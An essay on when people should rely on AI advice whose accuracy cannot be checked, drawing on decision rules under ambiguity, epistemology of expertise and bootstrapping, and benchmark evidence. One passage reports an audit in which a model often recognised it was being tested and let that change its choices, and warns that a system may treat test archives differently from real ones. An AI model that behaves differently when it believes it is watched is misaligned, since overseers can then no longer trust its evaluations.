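Some philosophers and economists think these people are rational. They hold that the evidence supports a set of probabilities for black, ranging from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion.

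An AI system's accuracy can be ambiguous in the same way. When a laboratory has tested a random sample of 1,000 of the system's readings, its users know the odds that a reading is correct, much as a bettor knows the odds of drawing red. People who read an AI's report on ten million documents are closer to the position of someone betting on black, whose odds are unknown.

### Five rules for the same decision

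Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and all mistakes are equally bad. She knows that an AI system is between 50% and 90% accurate, but has no view on where in that range it falls. Should she defer to it?

She could choose a prior anyway. If she treats the two ends of the range as equally likely, the AI's expected accuracy is 70% and she should defer, as in the earlier calculation.

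The maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989, doesn't require a prior over the range. It scores each option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities and picks the option with the highest score. Deferring could give as few as 50 correct answers per 100, while deciding alone gives 60, so under this rule she should decide alone.

Many people find maxmin too pessimistic. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise:

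Value = (1 − α) × worst case + α × best case

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how optimistic the user is. Deferring is worth 50 + 40α, which is more than 60 if α is above ¼. The earlier result had the same threshold for the chance of having the 90% system, but α is an attitude, not a belief. Because she applies the same α to every option, even when different options do best in different circumstances, the rule can explain the common choices in Ellsberg's bets, which no prior can. Anyone with α below ½ makes those choices.

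Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the prior but change how it enters the decision. In their model, every option gets a score, and the person picks the option with the highest one:

Score = Σ μ(π) × φ(EU_π), added up over every π

Each π is one set of probabilities the person thinks might be right, which here means one possible accuracy. μ(π) is how likely the person thinks π is, EU_π is the option's expected utility if π is right, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected value. If φ flattens as payoffs rise, bad possibilities count for more and the person is averse to ambiguity.

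Suppose the user gives the two ends of the range equal weight. With φ(*x*) = √*x*, she values deferring as much as a guaranteed 68.5 correct answers per 100, so she defers. With φ(*x*) = −1/*x*³, which makes her much more cautious, the equivalent is 59.8, so she decides alone. As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the model approaches maxmin. The model's main advantage is that it separates the amount of ambiguity (μ) from how much the person minds it (φ). However, a user who can't supply μ can't apply the model.

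Minimax regret instead means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best option. If the user defers and the AI is 50% accurate, she gets 10 fewer correct answers per 100 than she would have alone. If she decides alone and the AI is 90% accurate, she gets 30 fewer than if she had deferred. Under this rule, she should defer. If she can split the questions, deferring on three-quarters of them limits the worst-case loss to 7.5 per 100, as before.

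So two cautious rules lead to opposite choices on the same facts, because maxmin protects the user against a low score and minimax regret against missing a much higher one.

### When the user's accuracy is ambiguous too

In the example, the user's accuracy was exactly 60%, but she can't check her own answers any more than she can check the AI's. Suppose her accuracy is between 40% and 70%. The table shows the value of each choice in correct answers per 100, with the number for deferring first and the number for deciding alone second. For minimax regret, the numbers are the most that each choice could lose. The expected-value and smooth rows give equal weight to the two ends of each range.

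| Rule | User is 60% accurate | User is 40% to 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | 70 and 60: defer | 70 and 55: defer |
| **Maxmin** | 50 and 60: decide alone | 50 and 40: defer |
| **Hurwicz** | 50 + 40α and 60: defer if α is above ¼ | 50 + 40α and 40 + 30α: defer |
| **Smooth model, φ(*x*) = −1/*x*³** | 59.8 and 60: decide alone | 59.8 and 47.6: defer |
| **Minimax regret** | 10 and 30: defer | 20 and 50: defer |

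Under maxmin, the user should now defer because her worst-case accuracy is lower than the AI's, even though the AI is no better than before. Deciding alone was the cautious choice in the first version only because that version treated her accuracy as known. She should still decide alone under maxmin if she has good evidence that she is between 55% and 65% accurate. She therefore has to consider how uncertain she is about her own accuracy as well as the AI's.

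Two separate ranges can also leave out how the two accuracies compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities points out that a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias can still know that one head is at least as likely as two in a row. Similarly, the user might know neither accuracy but have reason to think that the AI is at least as accurate as she is on any set of questions. Deferring then can't lower her accuracy on average, even though the ranges overlap.

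### The case for caution

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defended caution with a tennis example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice retells. A woman can bet on three matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, she knows nothing about the players in the second, and she knows that one player in the third is much better but not which one. Her information favors neither player in any match, so she should presumably give each a 50% chance of winning. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and not on the other two.

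Expected value is also the same for an AI system that was right on 70% of 1,000 random tests and one for which 70% is the midpoint of a guess. Cautious rules can value them differently. One such rule, which Ellsberg considered, gives weight ρ, the person's confidence in their best estimate, to the expected value on that estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst case. With a best estimate of 70% and a worst case of 50%, deferring is worth 50 + 20ρ, so a user who is 60% accurate should defer if ρ is above ½. Hill (2018) likewise defends giving confidence in beliefs a role in decisions, and argues that this handles severe uncertainty better than the standard Bayesian account.

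Opponents accept that the two systems differ but deny that the difference should affect an immediate choice between them. The tested system is easier to plan around, and further tests would be more useful on the untested one. But a user who can neither plan nor test further expects 70 correct answers from either system, and it's hard to say what she gains by rejecting the one she knows less about.

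Some aversion to ambiguity may be suspicion of people who know more. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, somebody else knows what is in the urn. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed this difference in knowledge but kept the ambiguity, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. Such suspicion supports caution towards a vendor that has tested its system and won't publish the results, since they may be bad. A user with a single prior could reason the same way. But this suspicion gives no reason for caution about a system whose accuracy nobody knows.

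When outcomes are hidden, a user who wrongly defers to the AI will never discover her mistake, which strengthens the case for caution. But she also won't find out if she was wrong to refuse, and in the original example that mistake could do her more harm.

### Where does the range come from?

Maxmin depends only on the bottom of the AI's accuracy range, so a user who is 60% accurate should defer to a system that is between 61% and 70% accurate, but not to one that is between 59% and 99% accurate. Minimax regret depends on both ends. If the user's accuracy is known, the user should defer when the midpoint of the AI's range is higher. For the same user, if the AI's range is 50% to 90%, lowering the bottom to 20% would move the midpoint from 70% to 55% and reverse the advice.

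This is awkward because the user turned to ranges to avoid inventing a precise number, and a range has two precise ends. She could use a range for each end, but those ranges would have ends too. The practical reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities is that people should make their model of belief only as complicated as the problem requires. The exact figure often won't matter. In the original example, maxmin gives the same advice for any lower limit below 60%.

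Evidence can sometimes set the range of the AI's possible accuracy. The earlier user, who was right 60% of the time, could tell from how often she disagreed with the AI that it was between 30% and 90% accurate. She should decide alone under maxmin, while both options are equally good under minimax regret, because either could be as much as 30 percentage points less accurate than the other.

A range of probabilities can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose a user knows that an AI is either 90% or 50% accurate, but thinks the chance that it is the 90% system could be anything from 0% to 100%. She checks ten answers and nine are right. Her range is still 0% to 100%, because updating on evidence never changes a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. If she had started with a range of 10% to 90%, the same ten answers would have narrowed it to between 82% and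 99.7%. The statistician Peter Walley concluded that complete ignorance is a poor starting point for practical problems, but that something close to it can work well. When nobody can check the AI's answers, neither range can be narrowed in this way.

### Refusing free advice

With a single prior, free advice never lowers expected value, as Good's theorem shows. Under maxmin, a doctor can have reason to refuse it.

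Suppose a doctor is exactly 60% confident that treatment A is better than B. She thinks the AI is between 50% and 90% accurate, whichever treatment is better and whatever her own reasons are. If it recommends A, her confidence in A becomes a range of 60% to 93%. If it recommends B, the range is 14% to 60%. Her confidence becomes less precise whichever treatment the AI recommends, which is called dilation.

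After hearing "B", she uses maxmin to compare the worst cases. Prescribing A could have as little as a 14% chance of being right, while prescribing B has at least a 40% chance, so she prescribes B. She would therefore follow the AI whichever answer it gave. But before she asks, her worst-case chance of being right is 50% if she follows the AI and 60% if she doesn't ask. If she can foresee what she would do, she should not ask, even though the answer is free and she thinks the AI is no worse than a coin toss.

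The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation shows something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. In his example, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up. Your confidence in heads was 50%, but now it should range from 0% to 100%, because the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true. The same would have happened with the negation facing up. White objects that if you know your confidence will range from 0% to 100% whichever side you see, it should already have that range before you look.

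Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the range leaves out how each committee member responds. In the doctor's case, a member who thinks the AI is 90% accurate raises the probability of A to 93% or lowers it to 14%, depending on the advice, and these average to 60% when weighted by how likely each is. A member who thinks it is 50% accurate stays at 60%. Each member updates correctly, and they disagree afterwards because they disagree about how good the advice is. That seems reasonable for someone who has just heard from an advisor of unknown quality. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that effects similar to dilation arise in a much broader class of theories.

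This explains why the range widens, but not why anyone should turn down free advice. Turning it down breaks a rule that Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*. The doctor could respect the rule by committing to a complete plan in advance, such as asking the AI and prescribing A regardless. Asking then neither harms nor helps, and if the AI recommends B, prescribing A violates maxmin at that point. Since most AI advice is nearly free, this is a serious problem for maxmin as a guide to using it.

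### Considering options one at a time

The philosopher Adam Elga raises a related problem about series of choices. Someone offers you two bets on a coin of unknown bias. With one, you lose $10 on heads and win $15 on tails. With the other, you win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. Each bet could lose money on average, so a cautious person might refuse both, but accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

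The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose a user who is 60% accurate knows that one of two systems is 90% accurate and the other 50%, but not which. Under maxmin, she should reject each system when she considers it alone. Yet if she gave each system half the questions, she would get 70% right whichever was better. The obvious reply is that she should compare all the available policies together, in which case maxmin recommends the split. Elga also conceded, after other philosophers pointed it out, that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets.

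Minimax regret has its own difficulty because adding an option that she doesn't choose can change her choice between the other two. With one system available, she minimized her maximum regret by deferring to it. With two, deferring to either could give her 40 fewer correct answers per 100 than the best option, while deciding alone could give her 30 fewer. If she has to use one policy for every question, she now minimizes her maximum regret by deciding alone.

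### How people respond to ambiguous accuracy

A person may reject an AI system's advice because they expect it to be wrong or because they dislike using algorithms, two causes that *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes. Ambiguity aversion is another possible cause. It should make people rely less on an advisor, whether AI or human, when the advisor's accuracy is given as a range instead of a single figure at the range's midpoint.

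*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* comes closest to separating people's attitudes to ambiguity from their beliefs about accuracy. The experiment measured both for human and machine-learning financial forecasters, and paid participants according to their choices. Participants were somewhat drawn to ambiguity, about equally for both kinds of forecaster. They expected the machines to be more accurate, and this predicted greater trust in them. Beliefs mattered less for participants who were poor at distinguishing between different likelihoods of an accurate forecast. Neither ambiguity aversion nor dislike of algorithms held people back from trusting the machines in this experiment.

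In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants either chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, or handed the choice to the delegate they were offered, which was an AI or another participant. They learned nothing about how good the delegate was, and knew they would never find out what it chose. Among 800 people, most of them students, 17% of those offered an AI delegated to it, compared with 6.75% of those offered another participant. In a second study with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

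Most people kept the decision, which might equally reflect ambiguity aversion or a wish to choose for themselves. A general dislike of algorithms would produce the opposite gap between the two delegates. Hüholt and Szech suggest that ambiguity made it easier to think well of the AI. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's moral capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a human rated it at 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people assume whatever accuracy suits them when the true figure is unknown, which none of the five rules accounts for.

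Uncertainty about a human's bias can also affect whether people choose an AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* reports a study in which 369 people were asked whether they would want a human or an AI to decide on, for example, their job application or loan. 63% chose the human if the human was biased in their favour, and 19% did if the human was biased against them. When they didn't know which way the bias went, 63% chose the AI. They may have wanted to avoid ambiguity, or just wanted a fair procedure.

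*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 80 people, that varied how uncertain an AI's advice was. The AI gave a range for the price of a home, and the researchers measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. In the first experiment, people moved less when the range was wider. Whether the researchers attributed the width to natural variation in prices or to gaps in the AI's knowledge made no significant difference.

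In the second experiment, some participants saw separate ratings for these two sources of uncertainty. When both ratings were very low and a person's own estimate fell outside the AI's range, the person moved about 83% of the way to the AI's estimate. A very high rating for natural variation reduced this by 27 percentage points, and a very high rating for gaps in knowledge reduced it by 24. If people were especially averse to ambiguity, gaps in the AI's knowledge should have put them off more than natural variation did. But the samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference. They also varied the uncertainty of individual estimates, not how well people knew the system's overall accuracy.

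Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, has registered a more direct test, which is due to finish at the end of December 2026. Nguyen plans to have 300 people estimate the calories in photographed meals with an AI's help. Some will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, and others that it was accurate in between 65 and 95 and that no more precise figure is available. Both accuracy statements will be true, because Nguyen will first test the AI on 100 similar meals with known calorie counts. The range's midpoint is also 80, so under expected-value theory, the two groups should rely on the AI equally. Nguyen predicts that the range will reduce reliance among people who dislike ambiguity, as measured with urns like Ellsberg's, and increase it among people who like it. The study has no human advisor for comparison, and Nguyen warns that the sample is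 too small for a null result to count against the prediction.

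## The sceptical view, and whether a record on checkable questions carries over

Every rule for choosing under ambiguity needs at least a range for the system's accuracy. A sceptic denies that users have grounds for any range when nobody can check the answers. On this view, the advice may still be right, but nobody has a good reason to prefer it to other advice or to their own opinion, so a careful person would give it no weight. Philosophers developed this argument about moral advice and about their own intuitions.

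### Recognising an expert without an answer key

People can come to trust a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, because they can see for themselves whether it rained. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that moral questions allow no similar check. Someone who wonders whether an advisor is right about euthanasia can find out only by thinking about euthanasia, and a person who could do that well enough to grade the advisor would have little need for the advice.

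McGrath's puzzle is for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If there are such facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be sensible. Yet most of us find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong purely because someone else said so. The lack of an independent check would explain why, since without one we can't tell who the moral experts are, even if there are some.

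People who use their own judgement as the answer key can rate an advisor who merely copies their opinions above one who is always right. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no moral questions. A perfect advisor agrees with this person 70% of the time and so appears to be 70% accurate. An advisor who is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the person's, appears to be 66% accurate, and a coin flip appears to be 50% accurate. The person ranks these three correctly, which is more than the sceptic might expect, but an advisor who copies the person's opinions appears to be 100% accurate.

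Realists could escape the puzzle by denying that anyone is better placed than anyone else. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses a version of this reply based on a theory of vagueness. On that theory, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but nobody can find out what it is. The paper rejects the reply for morality, and it is even less plausible for some AI advice. A system that has processed ten million documents is clearly better placed to describe them than a person who has read a few hundred, but the person can't tell whether the system has made good use of its position.

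Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, makes a similar argument about intuitions, the immediate judgements philosophers use to test their theories. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, doubters could test his telescope by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to see whether the building looked the same. Philosophers have no independent way to check their intuitions about justice or knowledge. If they had a theory good enough to check those intuitions against, they would no longer need the intuitions.

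Making theory and intuition fit each other doesn't help much either. Cummins describes reflective equilibrium, the usual method of adjusting each to the other, as ordinary scientific practice under a new name. People build a theory to fit their observations and may dismiss an observation that doesn't fit as noise. Whether that dismissal seems plausible depends partly on the theory itself, so theory and intuition can fit well and still share a mistake. A user who adjusts their own views and an AI system's advice until the two agree has the same problem.

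### Deferring to a moral advisor

Alison Hills gives a reason not to defer to a moral advisor even if people could identify a reliable one. In her example, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong, and believes the answer without thinking it through. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out whether it is also wrong to eat eggs or wear leather. Hills thinks people should aim for this understanding, partly because acting well involves acting for the reasons that make an action right.

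David Enoch replies that a person who refuses to defer for the sake of their own understanding may be putting other people at risk. He imagines noticing that he usually supports his country's wars when they begin and regrets it afterwards, while his friend Alice tends to hold from the start the view he reaches later. If he follows Alice when another war is about to begin, he is less likely to support an unjust one. Paulina Sliwa adds that people sensibly ask for moral advice all the time, for instance when they are too angry to judge a quarrel fairly. She thinks Eleanor's case seems odd largely because the question is so controversial. It would also be odd to adopt one friend's answer to an economics question on which experts disagree.

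Hills's argument is strongest when the person deciding owes someone an explanation. A judge who adopts an AI system's verdict in a contested case without understanding it can't give the losing party proper reasons. The argument is much weaker for a doctor, because the patient cares more about getting the better treatment than about what the doctor understands. Even the judge could ask the system for arguments and assess them, and might gain understanding that way without deferring to the system.

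Neither Enoch nor Sliwa fully answers McGrath, since both assume that people can sometimes recognise a good moral advisor. Enoch's example offers a partial answer, because he judges Alice by his own later views. By then he knows how many people died and his enthusiasm has faded, so his later view is probably better than his first. But he and Alice could still share a prejudice that neither ever loses.

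### Why a source cannot certify itself

If nobody else can check a system, having it check itself runs into a general problem that William Alston studied under the name epistemic circularity. Suppose someone tries to show that sight is reliable by listing occasions when they seemed to see a cup and there really was a cup. The argument isn't circular in the usual way, because the claim that sight is reliable isn't one of its premises. But the person knows about each cup only by looking, so every premise depends on sight. Alston pointed out that a crystal-ball gazer could compile an equally impressive record by using the ball to check the ball.

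Jonathan Vogel's version of the problem is about a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, on which every step seems legitimate if the gauge is in fact reliable. Stewart Cohen showed that the same problem affects any theory that allows people to gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable.

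Bayes' theorem shows why Roxanne has learned nothing. Her procedure always records a match, whether the gauge works or not:

Pr(match | gauge works) / Pr(match | gauge is broken) = 1/1

A thousand matches would not change the odds that the gauge works. If Roxanne used a dipstick instead, and a working gauge matched it 90% of the time and a broken one 30% of the time, each match would triple those odds, and five in a row would multiply them by 243. A user who asks an AI system to grade its own answers repeats Roxanne's mistake to the extent that the grades come from the same process as the answers.

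Circularity is a problem for the sceptic too. Nobody can check sight, memory and reasoning all at once without using at least one of them, so a sceptic who rejects every source that hasn't been independently checked must also reject the reasoning behind that rule. A more moderate sceptic could accept these basic faculties and demand checks only for new instruments and advisors. But people also trust some memories that nobody can check, such as what a friend said on a walk years ago, and they seem to have a good reason to, since their memories of other conversations have usually turned out to be right.

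### What a record on checkable questions assumes

The same reasoning is the main answer to the sceptic about AI. If a system has usually been right on questions people could check, that is evidence that it is right on questions they can't. The track-record argument for deferring to authorities depends on this inference whenever the answer to the present question will never be known.

Carrying a record over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones assumes that success has the same causes in both. Some of Galileo's critics doubted this about the telescope. Martin Horky wrote to Kepler in 1610 that it worked wonderfully on earth but gave false images of the heavens, where it showed some single stars as double. The worry was reasonable, since many scholars then thought the heavens were made of a different substance from the earth. Testing the telescope on more buildings wouldn't have settled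 it. Kepler's account of how lenses form images, published the following year, was more useful because it gave a reason to expect the telescope to bend light from the moon in the same way as light from a building.

For an AI system, the assumption can be put as a probability:

Expected accuracy on unchecked questions = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Here *c* is the system's accuracy on checked questions, *r* is the probability that this accuracy carries over, and *b* is its accuracy if it doesn't. Suppose *c* is 95% and *b* is 50%, the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. A user who is 60% accurate should then defer if *r* is above 22%. If the system's errors on unchecked questions are systematic, so that *b* is only 30%, *r* has to be above 46%. Checking another 10,000 answers of the same kind would make *c* more precise but would hardly affect *r* or *b*.

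Deciding which questions are similar enough is the generality problem again, but it is easier to handle if we consider what causes a system to be right. Unlike the colour of a patient's folder, the amount of published research on the patient's disease is probably one of those causes.

Researchers can make the assumption true in a randomised trial. Suppose a system predicts each patient's chance of recovery on treatment A and on treatment B before the trial randomly assigns one of them. Doctors then see only one outcome per patient, but chance alone decided which of the two predictions they could check. If about 70% of the patients given A recover among those with a predicted 70% chance on A, then about 70% of the patients given B who had the same prediction for A would also have recovered on A. The record carries over to outcomes nobody will ever see, as long as the predictions don't affect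 the patients' care. As with any trial, the share of patients for whom the advice was correct remains unknown.

### How people came to trust thermometers

No trial can do this for the ten million documents or for a contested court case. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), gives the best reason to think that people can still extend a standard gradually. To show that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a scientist would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, which nobody could measure without a thermometer they already trusted.

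People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. People accepted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives one reading for it.

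Experimenters then looked for events that always happened at the same reading, such as water boiling under fixed conditions, and marked a numerical scale between them. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed across the whole range. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that the remaining types were right.

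One extension failed badly. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of his kilns, which were far too hot for a mercury thermometer, so he measured how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He worked out how his scale related to Fahrenheit's at lower temperatures and assumed that the same relationship held at higher ones. This gave a melting point for gold of 5,237°F, but the modern figure is about 1,950°F. Later experimenters measured high temperatures in several unrelated ways, including the expansion of platinum and the amount of ice a hot object could melt. Their results differed, but were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's.

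So the history supports extending a standard in short steps, with several physically different methods covering each new range, but not extrapolating a long way from one method, however well it works where people can check it. Someone who trusts a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas because of its score on exam questions is making the same kind of long extrapolation as Wedgwood.

### Records in forecasting and physics

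AI systems now have excellent records on some difficult questions whose answers eventually become known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its separate benchmark, ForecastBench.

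On questions like these, the best bots deserve about as much trust as the professionals. But tournament organisers choose questions that will resolve within months, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. If a minister asks what unemployment would have been without last year's tax cut, neither the bots' records nor the professionals' directly cover that question.

*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, gives a reason to doubt that success on checkable questions would carry over to uncheckable ones. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score very well by repeating the price. These results don't show that any system did so, and a small advantage over the market would be hard to detect. But there is no market price for what unemployment would have been, so a system that relied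 on prices would have nothing to use in their place.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Its score looked lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors in it, and the model was right in all of these cases.

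This is encouraging because it shows that an answer key can reveal a system to be better than the people who wrote the key. McGrath's moral advisor can't easily benefit in this way. The physicists could recheck a calculation and find a step they recognised as a mistake, but a judge who disagrees with an AI system about a contested case may find no such step and have only two conflicting opinions.

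The process could also miss errors that the model and the experts shared, because there would have been no mismatch to investigate. Such errors are unlikely when answers are hard to guess, but some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so their errors may not have been fully independent of the model's.

Even without web access, the model solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, although many of them depend on published formulas. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. The record is therefore most informative about questions with a similar literature behind them. It is less informative about which questions are worth asking, since a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a problem. The researchers report from experience, without figures, that agents are poor at switching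 to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard, and that they often propose problems that dwell on uninteresting details.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Unchecked questions may also be harder than checked ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty with a model from educational testing:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

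Here θ is the ability of the AI system and β is the difficulty of the question. If θ is 3 units higher than β, the system is right 95% of the time. On questions 3 units harder than these, it is right only 50% of the time. Even a user who knows θ exactly needs β to work out how likely the system is to be right. Researchers estimate β from which systems answer the question correctly, so they need an answer key.

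Human judgement of how hard a question is is a poor guide to its difficulty for a language model. Kordi and colleagues took the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions and compared each question's difficulty for the models with human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, and in some other sets longer answers went with slightly easier questions. An unchecked question that looks no harder than the ones a system gets right may therefore be much harder for the system.

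They also sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models became less accurate than before training. Earlier work was more hopeful. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a model prompted with third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as one prompted with college problems. Kordi and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because human measures of difficulty put many questions that are easy for models into the "hard" group.

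The models in the newer study had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems people now use. Such experiments also test whether the benefits of training carry over, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a test score does.

Changing a question's form can matter more than changing its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems, such as three-step plans, usually helped with harder ones of the same form, such as five-step plans. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, ordinary training gave almost no benefit or made performance worse, although a two-stage curriculum helped considerably.

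Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict the result of the model's check of its own answer. A classifier trained on questions about whether one sentence follows from another also worked well on trivia questions (AUC 0.93), but one trained on trivia was close to chance on the sentence questions (AUC 0.59). A team that tested only the first direction could easily have concluded that the two tasks were interchangeable.

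A model may do well on checkable questions partly because they are checkable. Developers can train it on such questions by having a program reward correct answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that this method depends on a clean signal, which tasks don't provide when people disagree about the right answer. The questions people can use to test a model are therefore often the ones developers could train it on most effectively, so its test score is likely to overstate its accuracy on questions that can't be checked.

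*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers trained several models with the same method and varied only the prompts and the reward. About 1,000 checkable prompts were enough for most of the improvement on checkable tasks, while performance on open-ended tasks kept improving as the researchers added chat prompts. Training on checkable questions alone evidently left a good deal of open-ended skill undeveloped. The open-ended answers may not have become more accurate, because those tasks are judged by what people prefer.

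This favours short steps like the ones that worked for thermometers. Nobody can check the report on the ten million documents, but a team could test the same system on altered copies of the archive. They could plant a trend in some copies and see whether the system finds it. In others, they could shuffle the documents' dates, which destroys any real trend over time, and see whether the system reports one anyway. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 planted trends and reports a trend in 5 of 100 shuffled copies. If it performs similarly on the real archive, a report of a trend multiplies the odds that there is one by 90/5, or 18. Someone who started at even odds would become about 95% confident.

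The system might recognise an altered archive as a test and treat it differently from the real one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that when the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice. Real trends may also be subtler than planted ones. The team could plant fainter and fainter trends to find out where the system starts to miss them, but they would have to guess how faint the real ones are.

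## Must the user have reason to think the system reliable?

A team may test a system on altered copies of an archive and find it very accurate, but someone who reads the system's report on the real archive may never hear of the test. The rival standards disagree about whether that reader should believe the report. They also disagree about whether a reader should believe it after seeing impressive test results that somebody faked.

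### Four doctors

In each of the following cases, an AI system recommends treatment A and a doctor must decide whether to adopt its answer. All mistakes are equally bad, and nobody will ever learn which treatment was better for the patient. The accuracy figures are assumed for these examples, and nobody in the hospital could measure them directly.

1. The system picks the better treatment for 90% of patients, but the doctor has no evidence of this. It is an unlabelled program on the ward's computer. Alone, she would be right for 60%.
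2. The system is right for only 40% of patients. The doctor has read trials and expert reviews that make 90% the sensible estimate, but the developer fabricated the data behind them. Alone, she would again be right for 60%.
3. The system is right for about 60% of patients, and the doctor's evidence points to that figure. She is new to the disease and has good reason to think she would be right for only 52%.
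4. The system is right for 80% of patients, and the doctor's evidence supports this. But she knows a fact about this patient that the system lacks, and the fact is nine times as likely if B is better than if A is. As in the earlier example, this leaves a 31% chance that A is better.

The table shows whether each standard tells the doctor to adopt the recommendation.

| | 1. Reliable system, no evidence | 2. Unreliable system, excellent evidence | 3. Mediocre system, worse doctor | 4. Reliable system, missing fact |
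|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome-based** | Right for 90% of such patients | Right for 40% | Right for 60% | Right for 31% |
| **Reliabilist** | Yes | No | Not as a firm belief | No |
| **Evidentialist** | No | Yes, with about 90% confidence | Yes, with about 60% confidence | No |
| **Decision-theoretic** | No, unless her prior favours the system | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Sceptical** | No reason to | No reason to | No reason to | No reason to |

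The outcome-based row contains percentages because that standard cannot be applied to a doctor until someone knows which treatment was better. Each percentage is how often she would meet the standard by adopting the answer.

In case 1, only the simple reliabilist says that the doctor's reliance on the program is appropriate. The evidentialist points out that nothing the doctor knows supports the recommendation. If she therefore expects the program to do no better than a coin toss, then under decision theory she should rely on her own judgment, which is 60% accurate. But decision theory alone also allows her to guess that the program is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, which would put its expected accuracy at 70%, above the threshold for deferring. An evidentialist would object that she has no grounds for that guess.

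In case 2, the reliabilist and the sceptic both say no, the reliabilist because the system is inaccurate, which the doctor can't know. The sceptic denies that anyone could have such good evidence about advice that nobody can check. A sceptical doctor who decided alone would get 60 patients in 100 right instead of 40, but would also reject a genuine system for the same reason.

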